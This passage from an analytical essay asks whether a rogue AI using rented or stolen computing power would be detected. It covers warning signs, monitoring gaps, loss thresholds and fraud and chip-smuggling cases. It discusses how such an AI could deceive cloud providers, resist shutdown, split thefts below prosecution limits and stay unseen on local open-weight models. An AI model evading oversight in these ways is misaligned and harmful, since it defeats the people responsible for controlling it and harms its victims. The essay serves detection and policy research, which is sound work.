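Many of them were probably right not to bother. Most of these incidents were phishing, meaning fraudulent emails or websites, and the median business put the cost of its worst incident at £0. But a firm can judge only its own losses. Someone who finds an unfamiliar program on a server, deletes it and loses an afternoon's work can't tell whether the same program is on a thousand other servers.

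Firms that did report usually didn't go to the police. Excluding those that told only their IT supplier or parent company, 26% reported to a bank or card company, 11% to an internet provider and 6% to the police. Fewer than 0.5% told the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency best placed to recognise something new. This pattern suits the routine route, since banks can block payments and internet providers can restrict connections, but it hinders the AI-specific route, which needs someone to compare several cases.

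Firms are more likely to act on an incident that harms them. After their worst incident, 61% of affected businesses took steps to prevent another, such as training staff or updating software. Among those that had lost money, files or other assets, 83% did. These measures protect the firm, but a rogue AI locked out of one company would keep operating elsewhere.

Individuals have other reasons not to report cybercrime. In the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026), victims said that their past experiences and perceptions of reporting had put them off, or that they worried about the consequences, including shame. In its submission to a parliamentary *Inquiry into the capability of law enforcement to respond to cybercrime* (2025), the institute says that most victims lose no money and that the authorities are more likely to hear about the largest losses. Yet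 the institute put the total cost of one class of cybercrime to Australian computer users at more than A$3 billion. A rogue AI could likewise do great harm in total while giving few victims a strong reason to report it.

### Evidence of a rogue AI, and who would receive it

An AI-specific response depends on somebody recognising that an AI is involved, and officials may not know what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two exercises in which participants worked through an imaginary loss-of-control incident. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the exercises exposed a gap in knowledge about what such an incident could lead to.

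One proposal includes a scale from 0 to 5 for how worried to be and a list of seven warning signs, among them deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Isolated incidents in real use belong at level 2. The marks of level 4 include three or more signs in a single case, widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. A rogue AI that lied to a cloud provider, rented GPUs and resisted removal would show three signs, so an official using the scale should take even a first case seriously. But the official would have to know all three facts, and the provider might know only that the customer had given a false name.

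Bollinger and colleagues ask what outsiders could find using open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. They list 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave, and rate each by how easy it is to find and how much it would prove. The most relevant trace here is an AI making unexpected connections or copying itself across machines. Public records of internet addresses and security certificates might reveal this, but the researchers rate it as hard to find from public sources alone. They think it would be fairly easy to find with cloud companies' private data, which regulators would probably have to compel the companies to share.

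Bollinger and colleagues have higher hopes for another trace, network traffic to the companies that run the leading AI models for customers. An agent that relies on one of those models has to contact it constantly, and there are few such companies to watch, so monitoring this traffic could work well. But an agent running an open-weight model on its own GPUs would not need to contact anyone, and the researchers acknowledge that fully local agents are close to invisible from outside.

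Conversations that users have posted online are much easier to collect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 of them and identified 698 credible incidents of AI systems scheming or behaving in related ways between October 2025 and March 2026. This is useful evidence about chatbots and agents that have users, but a rogue AI working for nobody might never have a conversation that someone could post.

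Another possible trace is activity at a pace no human could keep up, such as one agent's 56 hours of unbroken work on a code-sharing site. The researchers give this little weight because an AI could easily imitate human working hours. They also had no confirmed case of a rogue AI to test any of the 12 traces against.

The international monitoring body that Bollinger and colleagues propose doesn't exist yet. It would cost around $50 million over its first two or three years, paid mainly by philanthropists. It would gather evidence from researchers, governments and the public, and warn those who needed to know. Bollinger and colleagues say it would not regulate or respond to incidents, because they think one institution would do both jobs badly. If built, it would improve detection and recognition but leave others to decide whether to act.

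It would also have to persuade companies to share what they know. Independent monitors would have a mandate to investigate unusual activity, but cloud and AI providers, which have no such mandate, hold the data. The researchers suggest voluntary sharing, modelled on the schemes financial firms use to exchange signs of fraud. Those schemes can handle large volumes. Two industry bodies reported about three quarters of the fraud offences in the Home Office figures. But the schemes took years to build, and the firms that joined were already losing money to the same fraudsters.

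## What scale means and why it should matter

Ngo's example of a large rogue AI combined millions of dollars of compute with large-scale crime, but an operation can have one without the other. A cloud provider would notice how much a customer spends and a detective would ask how much the victims lost, so they can judge the size of the same operation very differently.

### Four ways to be large

A rogue AI operation could be large because it spends a lot on compute, runs on many chips or devices, has many victims, or does a lot of harm. The four invented operations below show how much an operation's size over a year can depend on the measure used. All four are based on an H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, which is typical in late 2026.

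| Operation | Compute | Chips or devices | Victims | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest translation business | $10 million, paid | 417 H100s | None | None |
| Hijacked cloud account | $1 million, stolen | 42 H100s | One company | A $1 million bill |
| TV-box botnet | About $1 million, stolen | 2 million TV boxes | Up to 2 million households | Slow televisions |
| Extortion of a hospital | $24,000, paid | One H100 | One hospital and its patients | A $5 million ransom and cancelled operations |

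The botnet has by far the most devices, but their combined compute equals that of only about 40 H100s. The translation business has ten times as much compute and has hurt nobody. The police would hear about the extortionist first, though it rents only a single chip.

The number of machines an AI breaks into is also a poor guide to harm. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, thinks a swarm of agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

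Nobody who might respond sees all four measures. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer uses and how much it spends, but rarely knows about the victims. The police may hear from the victims but probably don't know how much compute the offender used.

### How many chips a million dollars rents

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so for chips that run all the time:

chips = yearly spending ÷ (8,760 × price per chip-hour)

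At an illustrative $2 an hour, renting one chip for a year costs $17,520. For $1 million, an operation could rent about 57 chips for a year, for $10 million about 570, and for $100 million about 5,700. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, the number in a standard H100 server, those budgets pay for about 7, 71 and 713 copies.

Two dollars an hour is a little low for an H100 in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers of neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October. The median advertised price was $3.53.

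H100 rental prices vary a great deal with the terms. Nebius, a neocloud, has a list price of $4.50 an hour for an H100. It also rents out idle machines that it can take back at any moment, and customers on those terms paid an average of $1.34 over the 30 days to 6 December, according to the German market report *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026). At the expensive end, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's reserved eight-H100 machines at $47.757 an hour, or $5.97 per chip.

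| Price per H100-hour | $1 million a year | $10 million a year | $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.34 (Nebius, interruptible) | 85 chips, 10 copies | 852 chips, 106 copies | 8,519 chips, 1,064 copies |
| $2.00 (illustration) | 57 chips, 7 copies | 571 chips, 71 copies | 5,708 chips, 713 copies |
| $2.74 (neocloud transactions) | 42 chips, 5 copies | 417 chips, 52 copies | 4,166 chips, 520 copies |
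| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved) | 19 chips, 2 copies | 191 chips, 23 copies | 1,912 chips, 239 copies |

At $2.74 per chip per hour, a copy that runs on eight chips costs about $192,000 a year. Qwen3.5-122B, a smaller model, needs only two H100s, so $1 million would keep about 20 copies running for a year. The number of copies understates how much work an AI could do, because one copy can usually handle many tasks at once.

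The same money rented fewer chips when Ngo wrote. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average H100 price at $4.77 an hour in the second quarter of 2024, so $1 million rented 24 chips for a year. By January 2026 the price had fallen to $2.82, and $1 million rented about 40. If the threshold for when a rogue AI was too big had been a fixed sum of money, it would have allowed two thirds more chips by then.

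### A small customer in a very large market

None of these budgets would stand out much in the current market. In early 2026, when chips were scarce, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips and found that half the providers it asked had sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) treats the request as modest. At October's price, 64 H100s would cost about $1.5 million a year, more than Ngo's first million.

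Even $100 million may not count as large. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents chips to other AI companies, calling blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs "small". Five thousand H100s would cost $120 million a year. SemiAnalysis estimates that the leading AI companies typically sign deals for 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips at a time.

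Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and that Google's separate deal is worth about $920 million a month. Anthropic would then pay SpaceX around $100 million a day. At that rate, it would take Anthropic 14 minutes to spend the entire annual budget of a rogue AI with $1 million a year.

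But a provider compares a customer with its other customers, not with Anthropic. Nebius expects revenue of $3 billion to $3.4 billion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). A customer paying Nebius $1 million a year would account for about 0.03% of that, and one paying $100 million would account for about 3%. Senior staff would know the $100 million customer by name. At a small provider with a few hundred chips, even the $1 million customer would be important.

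Larger customers also have to deal with people. Most rentals, measured by value, last at least six months at a negotiated price, and providers typically want about 25% in advance. A customer renting $10 million of compute for a year would need $2.5 million up front and would probably talk to a salesperson. That gives the provider a good chance to ask who the customer is, although the salesperson mainly needs to know whether the customer can pay.

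How closely a provider checks its customers may depend on the market. SemiAnalysis found that providers could choose their customers during the shortage. By the end of the year, prices for smaller blocks were falling, and SpaceX was under pressure to fill its short-term leases. A provider with idle machines has less reason to turn away a customer who pays on time. Some customers had also begun subletting parts of their clusters, so a provider may not know who is using its chips.

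### How size could bring a response

Size could raise the chance of every step from detection to the decision to act.

The simplest effect of scale is that larger operations are easier to detect. An AI with 42 chips might have one account and make one payment a month. An AI with 4,166 chips needs either a contract that several people will read or many accounts. Each additional account, payment or machine gives someone another chance to notice something. More traces also make recognition easier, because an investigator with two odd accounts can compare them.

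Who suffers the loss matters as much as the total. A company that loses $1 million has lawyers, probably an insurer, and a board that will ask what happened. If 50,000 households lose $20 each, the total is the same, but few of them will report it.

Press attention could push officials to act, though journalists are at least as interested in novelty as in size. Anthropic's experiment used 15 TV boxes that cost about $825 altogether, and news outlets from Canada to South Korea covered it. The first confirmed rogue AI would probably make headlines even if it ran on a single rented machine, but the fiftieth might need to do something as serious as shutting down a hospital to get coverage.

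Security agencies are likely to care most about what is at risk. A small AI inside an electricity company's network would worry them more than a large one writing advertisements. They might also mistake a rogue AI for a foreign government's operation, which would still lead them to investigate it. The mistake is plausible because researchers at Google and Anthropic have already described state hackers using swarms of agents, as Sabin reports.

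### Loss thresholds

Some prosecutors set a minimum loss below which they won't normally take a case. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that federal prosecutors in Los Angeles usually refused mail fraud cases unless the victim had lost more than $250,000 (about $600,000 in today's money), up from an earlier minimum of $50,000. Postal inspectors knew about the limit and generally didn't spend time on complaints below it, so smaller frauds were also less likely to be investigated.

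At $2.74 an hour, $250,000 rents ten H100s for a year, and $600,000 rents 25, enough to run three copies of a model that needs eight chips. If similar limits applied now, a rogue AI could exceed one by stealing far less than the millions Ngo mentions, provided that a single victim bore the whole loss.

The Los Angeles limit was unusually high and is 36 years old, but federal prosecutors have continued to choose cases partly by size. According to LLRX, a legal research website, the priorities of US Attorneys, who run the local federal prosecutors' offices, are often linked to dollar thresholds. LLRX also reports that the FBI referred 2,194 cases of all kinds for prosecution in January 2020 and prosecutors accepted 899. Handberg (2025), a former federal prosecutor, studied eight years of fraud data and found that prosecutors were pursuing fewer cases involving smaller losses.

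The policy may be changing. McDonald (2026), in *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities*, told the staff of the US Justice Department's new fraud division that their mission was to prosecute fraud "no matter its size or complexity". He also cited an official estimate that the federal government alone loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Even the lower figure equals 233,000 frauds of $1 million each, so the division will have to leave most of them alone whatever its mission. McDonald also emphasized protecting taxpayers' money, so a cloud company with an unpaid bill isn't an obvious priority.

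The size of the loss also affects the sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which took effect on 1 November, adjusted the loss amounts for inflation. A loss of more than $750,000 but less than $2 million now adds 14 points to the score that judges use, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*. The longer sentence might make a $1 million case more attractive to a prosecutor, but only if there is a person to convict and not just a program.

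All of these thresholds concern losses. An AI that spent $100 million of honest earnings on compute would be under every one of them.

### Paid and stolen compute

Suppose a rogue AI uses 42 H100s for a year, which costs about $1 million. If it pays, the provider receives $83,000 a month from what looks like a small company, and nobody has a loss to report. The provider might still discover that the customer gave a false name, but it has little reason to check again while the customer keeps paying.

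If the AI steals the same compute, somebody has to account for the loss. A provider that accepted a stolen card doesn't get paid. A company whose account the AI has hijacked gets a bill for machines it never ordered, and will probably call the provider the day it opens the bill. In both cases, whoever loses money can identify the machines, and the provider can switch them off.

It is hard to steal $1 million of compute from one provider. A provider that bills monthly and closes the account as soon as a payment fails loses about $83,000, one month's worth. To keep 42 chips running for a year, the AI would have to find about twelve accounts, one after another. Providers would handle each unpaid bill routinely, and the AI would lose its machines if it didn't find the next account in time.

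Yet if a $1 million loss were split evenly among twelve providers, each would lose about $83,000, which would have been too small a case for the Los Angeles prosecutors of 1990 to take. By closing accounts quickly, the providers would limit their own losses but also make the police less likely to investigate the full $1 million. Stolen compute is therefore much more likely than paid compute to bring a response, though providers may do no more than close accounts.

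Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, thinks the cost of compute will restrain AI botnets. He told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost little to run once attackers have taken over the devices, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and compute. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company behind a commercial model can cut the agents off, and attackers who switch to an open-weight model still have to pay for chips.

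The need for money limits how fast an AI can grow. But someone has to be willing to use that need to stop it, and a provider doesn't want to cut off a reliable customer. Lee's argument also assumes that an AI with an open-weight model pays for its chips. An AI that steals them avoids the cost, but then it has victims who want it shut down.

### Staying small in many places

A $10 million fraud against one bank would pass any of the thresholds above. If an AI took the same amount from 500 people, each would lose $20,000. That is about the average loss in the complaints the FBI received in 2025, so the authorities would see 500 ordinary cases instead of one large one.

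American prosecutors have faced this problem with cargo theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Charging Theft From Interstate Shipment* allows them to have the FBI refer only thefts above a minimum value, such as $100 or $250, and encourages them to set dollar thresholds to save resources. It also warns that shippers often suffer a series of minor thefts, which together can account for more than 80% of cargo losses, so a prosecutor who looked only at large thefts could miss most of the losses.

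Splitting an operation into parts that each fall below a threshold protects it only until someone adds them up. An investigator who connected the 500 complaints would have a $10 million case.

### Growing faster than the response

A rogue AI may also grow large before anyone acts, and paid and stolen compute differ here too. Suppose an AI starts with one copy on eight rented chips, earns 10% more than its rent every month and spends the surplus on more chips. It would double in size about every seven months and take nearly three and a half years to reach $10 million a year, even if it always found customers and chips. A six-month investigation would catch it before it doubled in size.

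A botnet could grow much faster. At the three-day doubling time used earlier for hijacked TV boxes, a three-month investigation would last 30 doublings, enough in theory to turn one device into more than a billion. In practice the AI would run out of vulnerable devices well before that. An authority that waited for a botnet to become large before opening a case would probably open it after the botnet had already stopped growing.

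People may come to depend on a slow-growing AI, which gives it a different advantage. If the translation business in the first table had only 50 customers, a provider could close it and few people would care. But switching it off would itself do harm if it had 50,000 customers, including hospitals that used it to talk to patients. The customers would complain, and the provider would lose a large account. Scher's doubt that the public would care about autonomous AIs applies better to a business like this than to a fraudster.

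### Three possible curves

If the chance of a response depends on size, it could do so in at least three ways.

The chance of a response might jump at a threshold. Under the Los Angeles rule, a fraud of $240,000 is almost as safe from prosecutors as one of $2,400, but a fraud of $260,000 is not. If society as a whole had a single threshold, an AI could stay just below it indefinitely. But a bank, a cloud provider and a prosecutor's office all have different limits, and two prosecutors' offices may differ as well. The overall chance of a response would therefore climb in many small steps as an operation grows past each limit.

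With enough steps, the result is close to a steady rise. Suppose that every $20,000 of losses has an independent 1% chance of leading to a serious investigation. For total losses of L dollars in a year, the chance of at least one investigation is:

P = 1 − 0.99^(L ÷ 20,000)

That gives about a 5% chance of a serious investigation for losses of $100,000, 40% for $1 million and 99% for $10 million. The 1% is invented, but the pattern follows from adding up many small chances. It fits Ngo's expectation that an AI with millions of dollars would struggle to escape attention. It also fits Segerie's worry, because an AI that did $100,000 of damage a year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years without a serious investigation.

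The chance of a response might also rise with scale and then fall. A tiny operation escapes notice and a medium-sized one attracts it, while a very large one has customers, money for lawyers and a provider that doesn't want to lose its business. This is plausible for an AI that makes its money honestly. It is much less plausible for one that steals, because larger losses don't make its victims want to keep it running. A very large criminal operation might be harder to shut down than a medium-sized one, but that would reduce the chance that a response succeeds, not the chance that anyone attempts one.

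How the chance of a response changes with size probably depends on which measure of size is growing. If harm grows, the chance should keep rising, fastest where the harm falls on a few victims who can each prove a large loss. If only the number of hijacked devices grows, the chance should rise more slowly, because each owner still loses very little. If only spending grows, the chance may barely rise, apart from the effect of the questions sellers ask before a big contract, and it could eventually fall. If a rogue AI gave up a $10 million translation business to extort hospitals from a single rented chip, it would use 1/400 as much compute, but the police would be far more likely to look for it.

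## How cloud fraud, hidden mining and chip smuggling were dealt with

For years, people have illegally obtained large amounts of computing by tricking cloud providers into supplying it, stealing electricity to run machines in rented houses, or smuggling restricted chips across borders. The providers, utilities and police who dealt with them faced many of the same choices they would face with a rogue AI. The useful facts about each case are how large the operation was, how long it ran, who noticed it, what prompted them to act and what the action achieved.

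The cases that reach the news are a biased sample. Suppose 100 people each steal $1 million of computing, and the authorities discover and stop 25 of them. The public record would show a perfect success rate, even though 75 thieves were never caught. The record also leaves out many quick successes, because a provider that closes a fraudulent account within an hour has no reason to announce it. Known cases can therefore show how a response unfolds once it starts, but not how likely a response is. Working out that likelihood requires an estimate of the total, including the operations nobody caught. Researchers have made such an estimate for smuggled chips, and Malaysia has a rougher one for stolen electricity.

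### Cloud computing that nobody paid for

Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of cloud computing between January and August 2021 without paying for it. He used it to mine cryptocurrency, running repetitive calculations that earn new coins, and made nearly $1 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Cryptojacking is mining with someone else's computers or electricity without permission. At the late-2026 price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 chip, $3.5 million would rent about 220 of them for eight months, enough to run 27 copies of a model that needs eight chips.

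DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* reports that Parks's two victims lost $2.5 million and more than $969,000. It infers from the prosecutors' descriptions that they were probably Amazon Web Services and Microsoft.

While the scheme was still running, the providers asked Parks about his odd data usage and growing unpaid balance. Parks, who had no students, told one of them that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. The US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) describes how he also talked the providers into giving him higher levels of service and letting him pay later.

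One provider eventually suspended Parks's accounts for non-payment and fraud, but this didn't stop him. He had opened five accounts there under various names, and twice he was using a new one within a day of losing the old one, according to Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*.

One company let Parks go far more than a month without paying because its staff treated him as a promising customer who had fallen behind. The scale of his computing use seems to have helped him, since a start-up with 10,000 students would need a lot of computing.

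Federal authorities arrested Parks in April 2024, 32 months after the scheme ended, so the arrest can't be what stopped the mining. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes.

Parks earned only about 28 cents for each dollar of computing he used, so the scheme was profitable only because he didn't pay for the computing. He had to turn the coins into dollars through cryptocurrency exchanges, an online payment firm and ordinary banks, which left a trail for investigators. A rogue AI that used stolen machines just to run itself would have nothing to sell, so it would leave less of a trail.

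In 2019 American prosecutors accused Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, of using stolen identities to obtain even more cloud computing, worth over $5 million, to mine cryptocurrency over a few months from October 2017. For a short time he was one of Amazon Web Services' largest users by volume of data. One of the identities belonged to a Californian game developer, whose finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone discovered the fraud. Singapore's police arrested him in September 2019, about a year and a half after the scheme ended.

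In a third case, Ukrainian police arrested a man in January 2024 for hijacking a well-known American provider's servers to mine cryptocurrency. Europol, the European Union's police agency, put his proceeds at more than $2 million. The investigation began when the provider gave Europol evidence of hijacked accounts, and police took about a year to find him.

Thieves can also steal access to an AI model without breaking into the machines that run it. Customers of a hosted model identify themselves with a key, effectively a long password, and anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense. In 2024 Microsoft found a group doing this with keys to its Azure OpenAI service. The group resold the access, along with tools for bypassing the safety filters, and some buyers used the service to make harmful images.

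Microsoft cut off the stolen keys. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people and got a court order to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four suspected developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. This response was much more thorough than the response to Parks. I doubt lost revenue explains it, since the images threatened Microsoft's reputation. It also worked quickly because every request had to pass through Microsoft's service, which would not be true of an open-weight model.

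### Mining behind closed doors

Bitcoin miners run their machines day and night, so electricity is their biggest running cost, and stealing it makes mining far more profitable. Malaysia's national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), lost RM4.57 billion to illegal mining between 2020 and August 2025 and found 13,827 premises involved, according to The Star's *Electricity theft from illegal bitcoin mining costs TNB RM4.57bil in losses* (2025). The German broadcaster DW converts the loss to more than $1 billion, which averages more than $70,000 per site.

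The state has put real effort into stopping it. TNB keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspicious premises and uses it to plan inspections. The Star's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (2025) reports that TNB carries out raids with the police, the tax authority, the anti-corruption commission and several other agencies. By 2025 peninsular Malaysia had 5.56 million smart electricity meters, and inspectors were using drones and handheld heat detectors, according to Free Malaysia Today's *5,133 kes curi elektrik sejak 2021, kerugian cecah RM41 juta* (2026). Since 2022 the authorities have seized over 75,000 mining machines and arrested 629 people, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

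The theft continues. In May 2026 a deputy minister put the losses at RM700 million a year (Malay Mail, *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister*, 2026), compared with an average of about RM806 million a year from 2020 to August 2025. If both estimates are right, the raids, meters and drones have coincided with a fall of about 13%. Losses might have risen a lot without them, since the price of bitcoin affects how many people try to steal electricity for mining.

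Officials find the mines in fairly ordinary ways. In February 2022, police raided two shophouses in the town of Banting and took 135 machines after TNB noticed suspicious meter readings, according to The Star's *Kuala Langat cops seize 135 crypto-mining rigs over electricity theft suspicions* (2022). In the northern state of Perlis, police raided seven premises after people complained about disruptions to their power supply, according to The Sun Daily's *Police bust illegal bitcoin mining, seize RM958,000 in equipment* (2026). They found 259 machines and estimated TNB's losses at RM15.55 million, which in dollars is close to what Parks took.

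Some hidden mines last much longer than others. In July 2026 police in Johor raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running for only about a month, and arrested three suspects, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). The larger operation in Perlis had probably run for much longer. At a house raided in Kuantan that May, ten machines were costing TNB about RM13,700 a month, or RM1,370 each. By a crude calculation, if the 259 machines in Perlis stole power at the same rate, they would have taken more than three and a half years to reach RM15.55 million.

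Officials can also act without a suspect. In the Kuantan raid, they cut off the electricity to that house and another one but arrested nobody, according to a news report on TNB's website. A year earlier, police in Terengganu had also seized equipment without making an arrest (The Vibes, *Bitcoin mining operation busted in Terengganu over illegal power theft*, 2025). Across the country, the authorities have arrested roughly one person for every 120 machines seized.

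China went further than Malaysia and banned mining in 2021. In 2020 it had about two thirds of the world's bitcoin mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share fell to practically zero in July and August 2021, just after the crackdown, and was about a fifth from September. The Cambridge researchers thought many miners had never stopped, and had hidden their location until the worst of the crackdown had passed. In October 2025 the industry tracker Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14%, the third largest in the world.

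These shares are uncertain because they rely on miners' internet addresses or on industry contacts. But they suggest that even a powerful state can't simply end covert computing once it decides to. The ban got rid of the largest and most visible mines, and many companies moved abroad. The mines that survived were ones that the state couldn't easily see or that local officials had little reason to look for.

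Both governments were more effective than they look, because they were fighting thousands of separate mining operators, and new people could start whenever it was profitable. If Malaysia had caught every illegal miner in 2023, it would have had more in 2024. A rogue AI, unlike illegal mining, can come back only from its surviving copies or from somebody releasing another one. But an AI in a rented data centre would never show up on a map of stolen electricity, because the data centre pays for the power.

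### Chips that went to China

The United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the clearest case here of a powerful government openly wanting to know where the computing power was.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much got through anyway. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimated the total in two ways. It first added up every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 of chips going missing on their way to a legitimate buyer, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips). Epoch discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to about 530,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that journalists and investigators find about a quarter of what goes missing.

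Epoch then estimated sales inside China by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It added a small amount for buyers who don't use dealers, and got about 700,000. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing in China.

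Much of the width of the range comes from the assumption about how much smuggling investigators detect, which is close to a guess. Epoch based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where the authorities detect about 25% and 33% respectively. The low end of the range would mean that most smuggled chips have already led to an investigation or an indictment, while the high end would mean that more than four fifths have gone unnoticed outside the trade.

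Dealers in restricted chips were easy to find in China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for the chips, many with photographs (CNAS, 2025). Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found dozens of dealers. Selling the chips isn't illegal in China, so the authorities best placed to shut the dealers down had no reason to do so.

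American prosecutors instead targeted the supply of chips. In December 2025 they announced Operation Gatekeeper, which centred on Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider operation. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty.

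The smuggling left many visible signs. The company had been inactive for ten years before it started buying chips, and it worked from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Its first shipment left for Singapore in November 2024, and three months later Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. In a related scheme in New Jersey, an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and the government seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

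Once investigators were inside the operation, they acted within a day. But about $50 million of Hsu's chips had already reached China. Epoch counts 1,776 of these chips, enough to run 222 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Florida, where prosecutors charged four people with using a company that called itself an estate agent to send chips to China. Two shipments carrying a total of 400 A100s got through, and investigators stopped two later ones, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Renting 400 A100s for a year would cost $3.5 million to $7 million, about the size of operation Ngo had in mind.

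### Size brought inspectors, and the inspectors could be fooled

In the largest case, a buyer in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that one of the manufacturer's co-founders, a manager in Taiwan and an outside "fixer" arranged the orders and sent many of the servers on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

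Orders this big attracted attention. The manufacturer's compliance staff carried out an audit, and the Commerce Department sent an inspector. But the conspirators had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, and security cameras recorded the fixer, Ting-Wei Sun, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them (the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* includes the stills). The arrests came in March 2026. Sun pleaded guilty that October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

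Another smuggler's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Scale triggered a check in both cases, as Ngo would expect, but neither check could show whether the chips were being smuggled.

Sellers sometimes did better, preventing the harm by not completing a sale. Prosecutors say that from May 2023 three people tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of companies in Thailand. Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities, and by February 2024 the purchase had apparently fallen through, according to The Daily Signal. The US Department of Justice announced charges two years later, in March 2026, in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

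In another case, Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles, is accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Soon after one order of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, arrived in Kuala Lumpur, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian firms in 2024. American authorities arrested him in October 2026.

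Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore whose imports differ from Nvidia's records by about 50,000 chips, which Epoch values at roughly $1.7 billion. The Commerce Department's monitoring flagged the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list, and American agents visited it and interviewed its chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

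According to the New York Times, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The government confirmed a criminal investigation only in November 2026, days after Nvidia's co-founder lost his job over a scandal linking him to a former Megaspeed executive. It announced no charges. Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) says the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

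If the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, the case counts against Ngo's view. The department responsible for dealing with such operations learned of one a thousand times larger than his "millions of dollars", and two years later nobody had been charged. If the suspicions are wrong, the case shows that investigators have to rule out an innocent explanation before they act, and that this takes longer with a large company that has lawyers and real customers.

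By that November the government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. The sentences can be light. In June 2026 a judge in California sentenced a defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Parks got the same sentence for his unpaid cloud bills.

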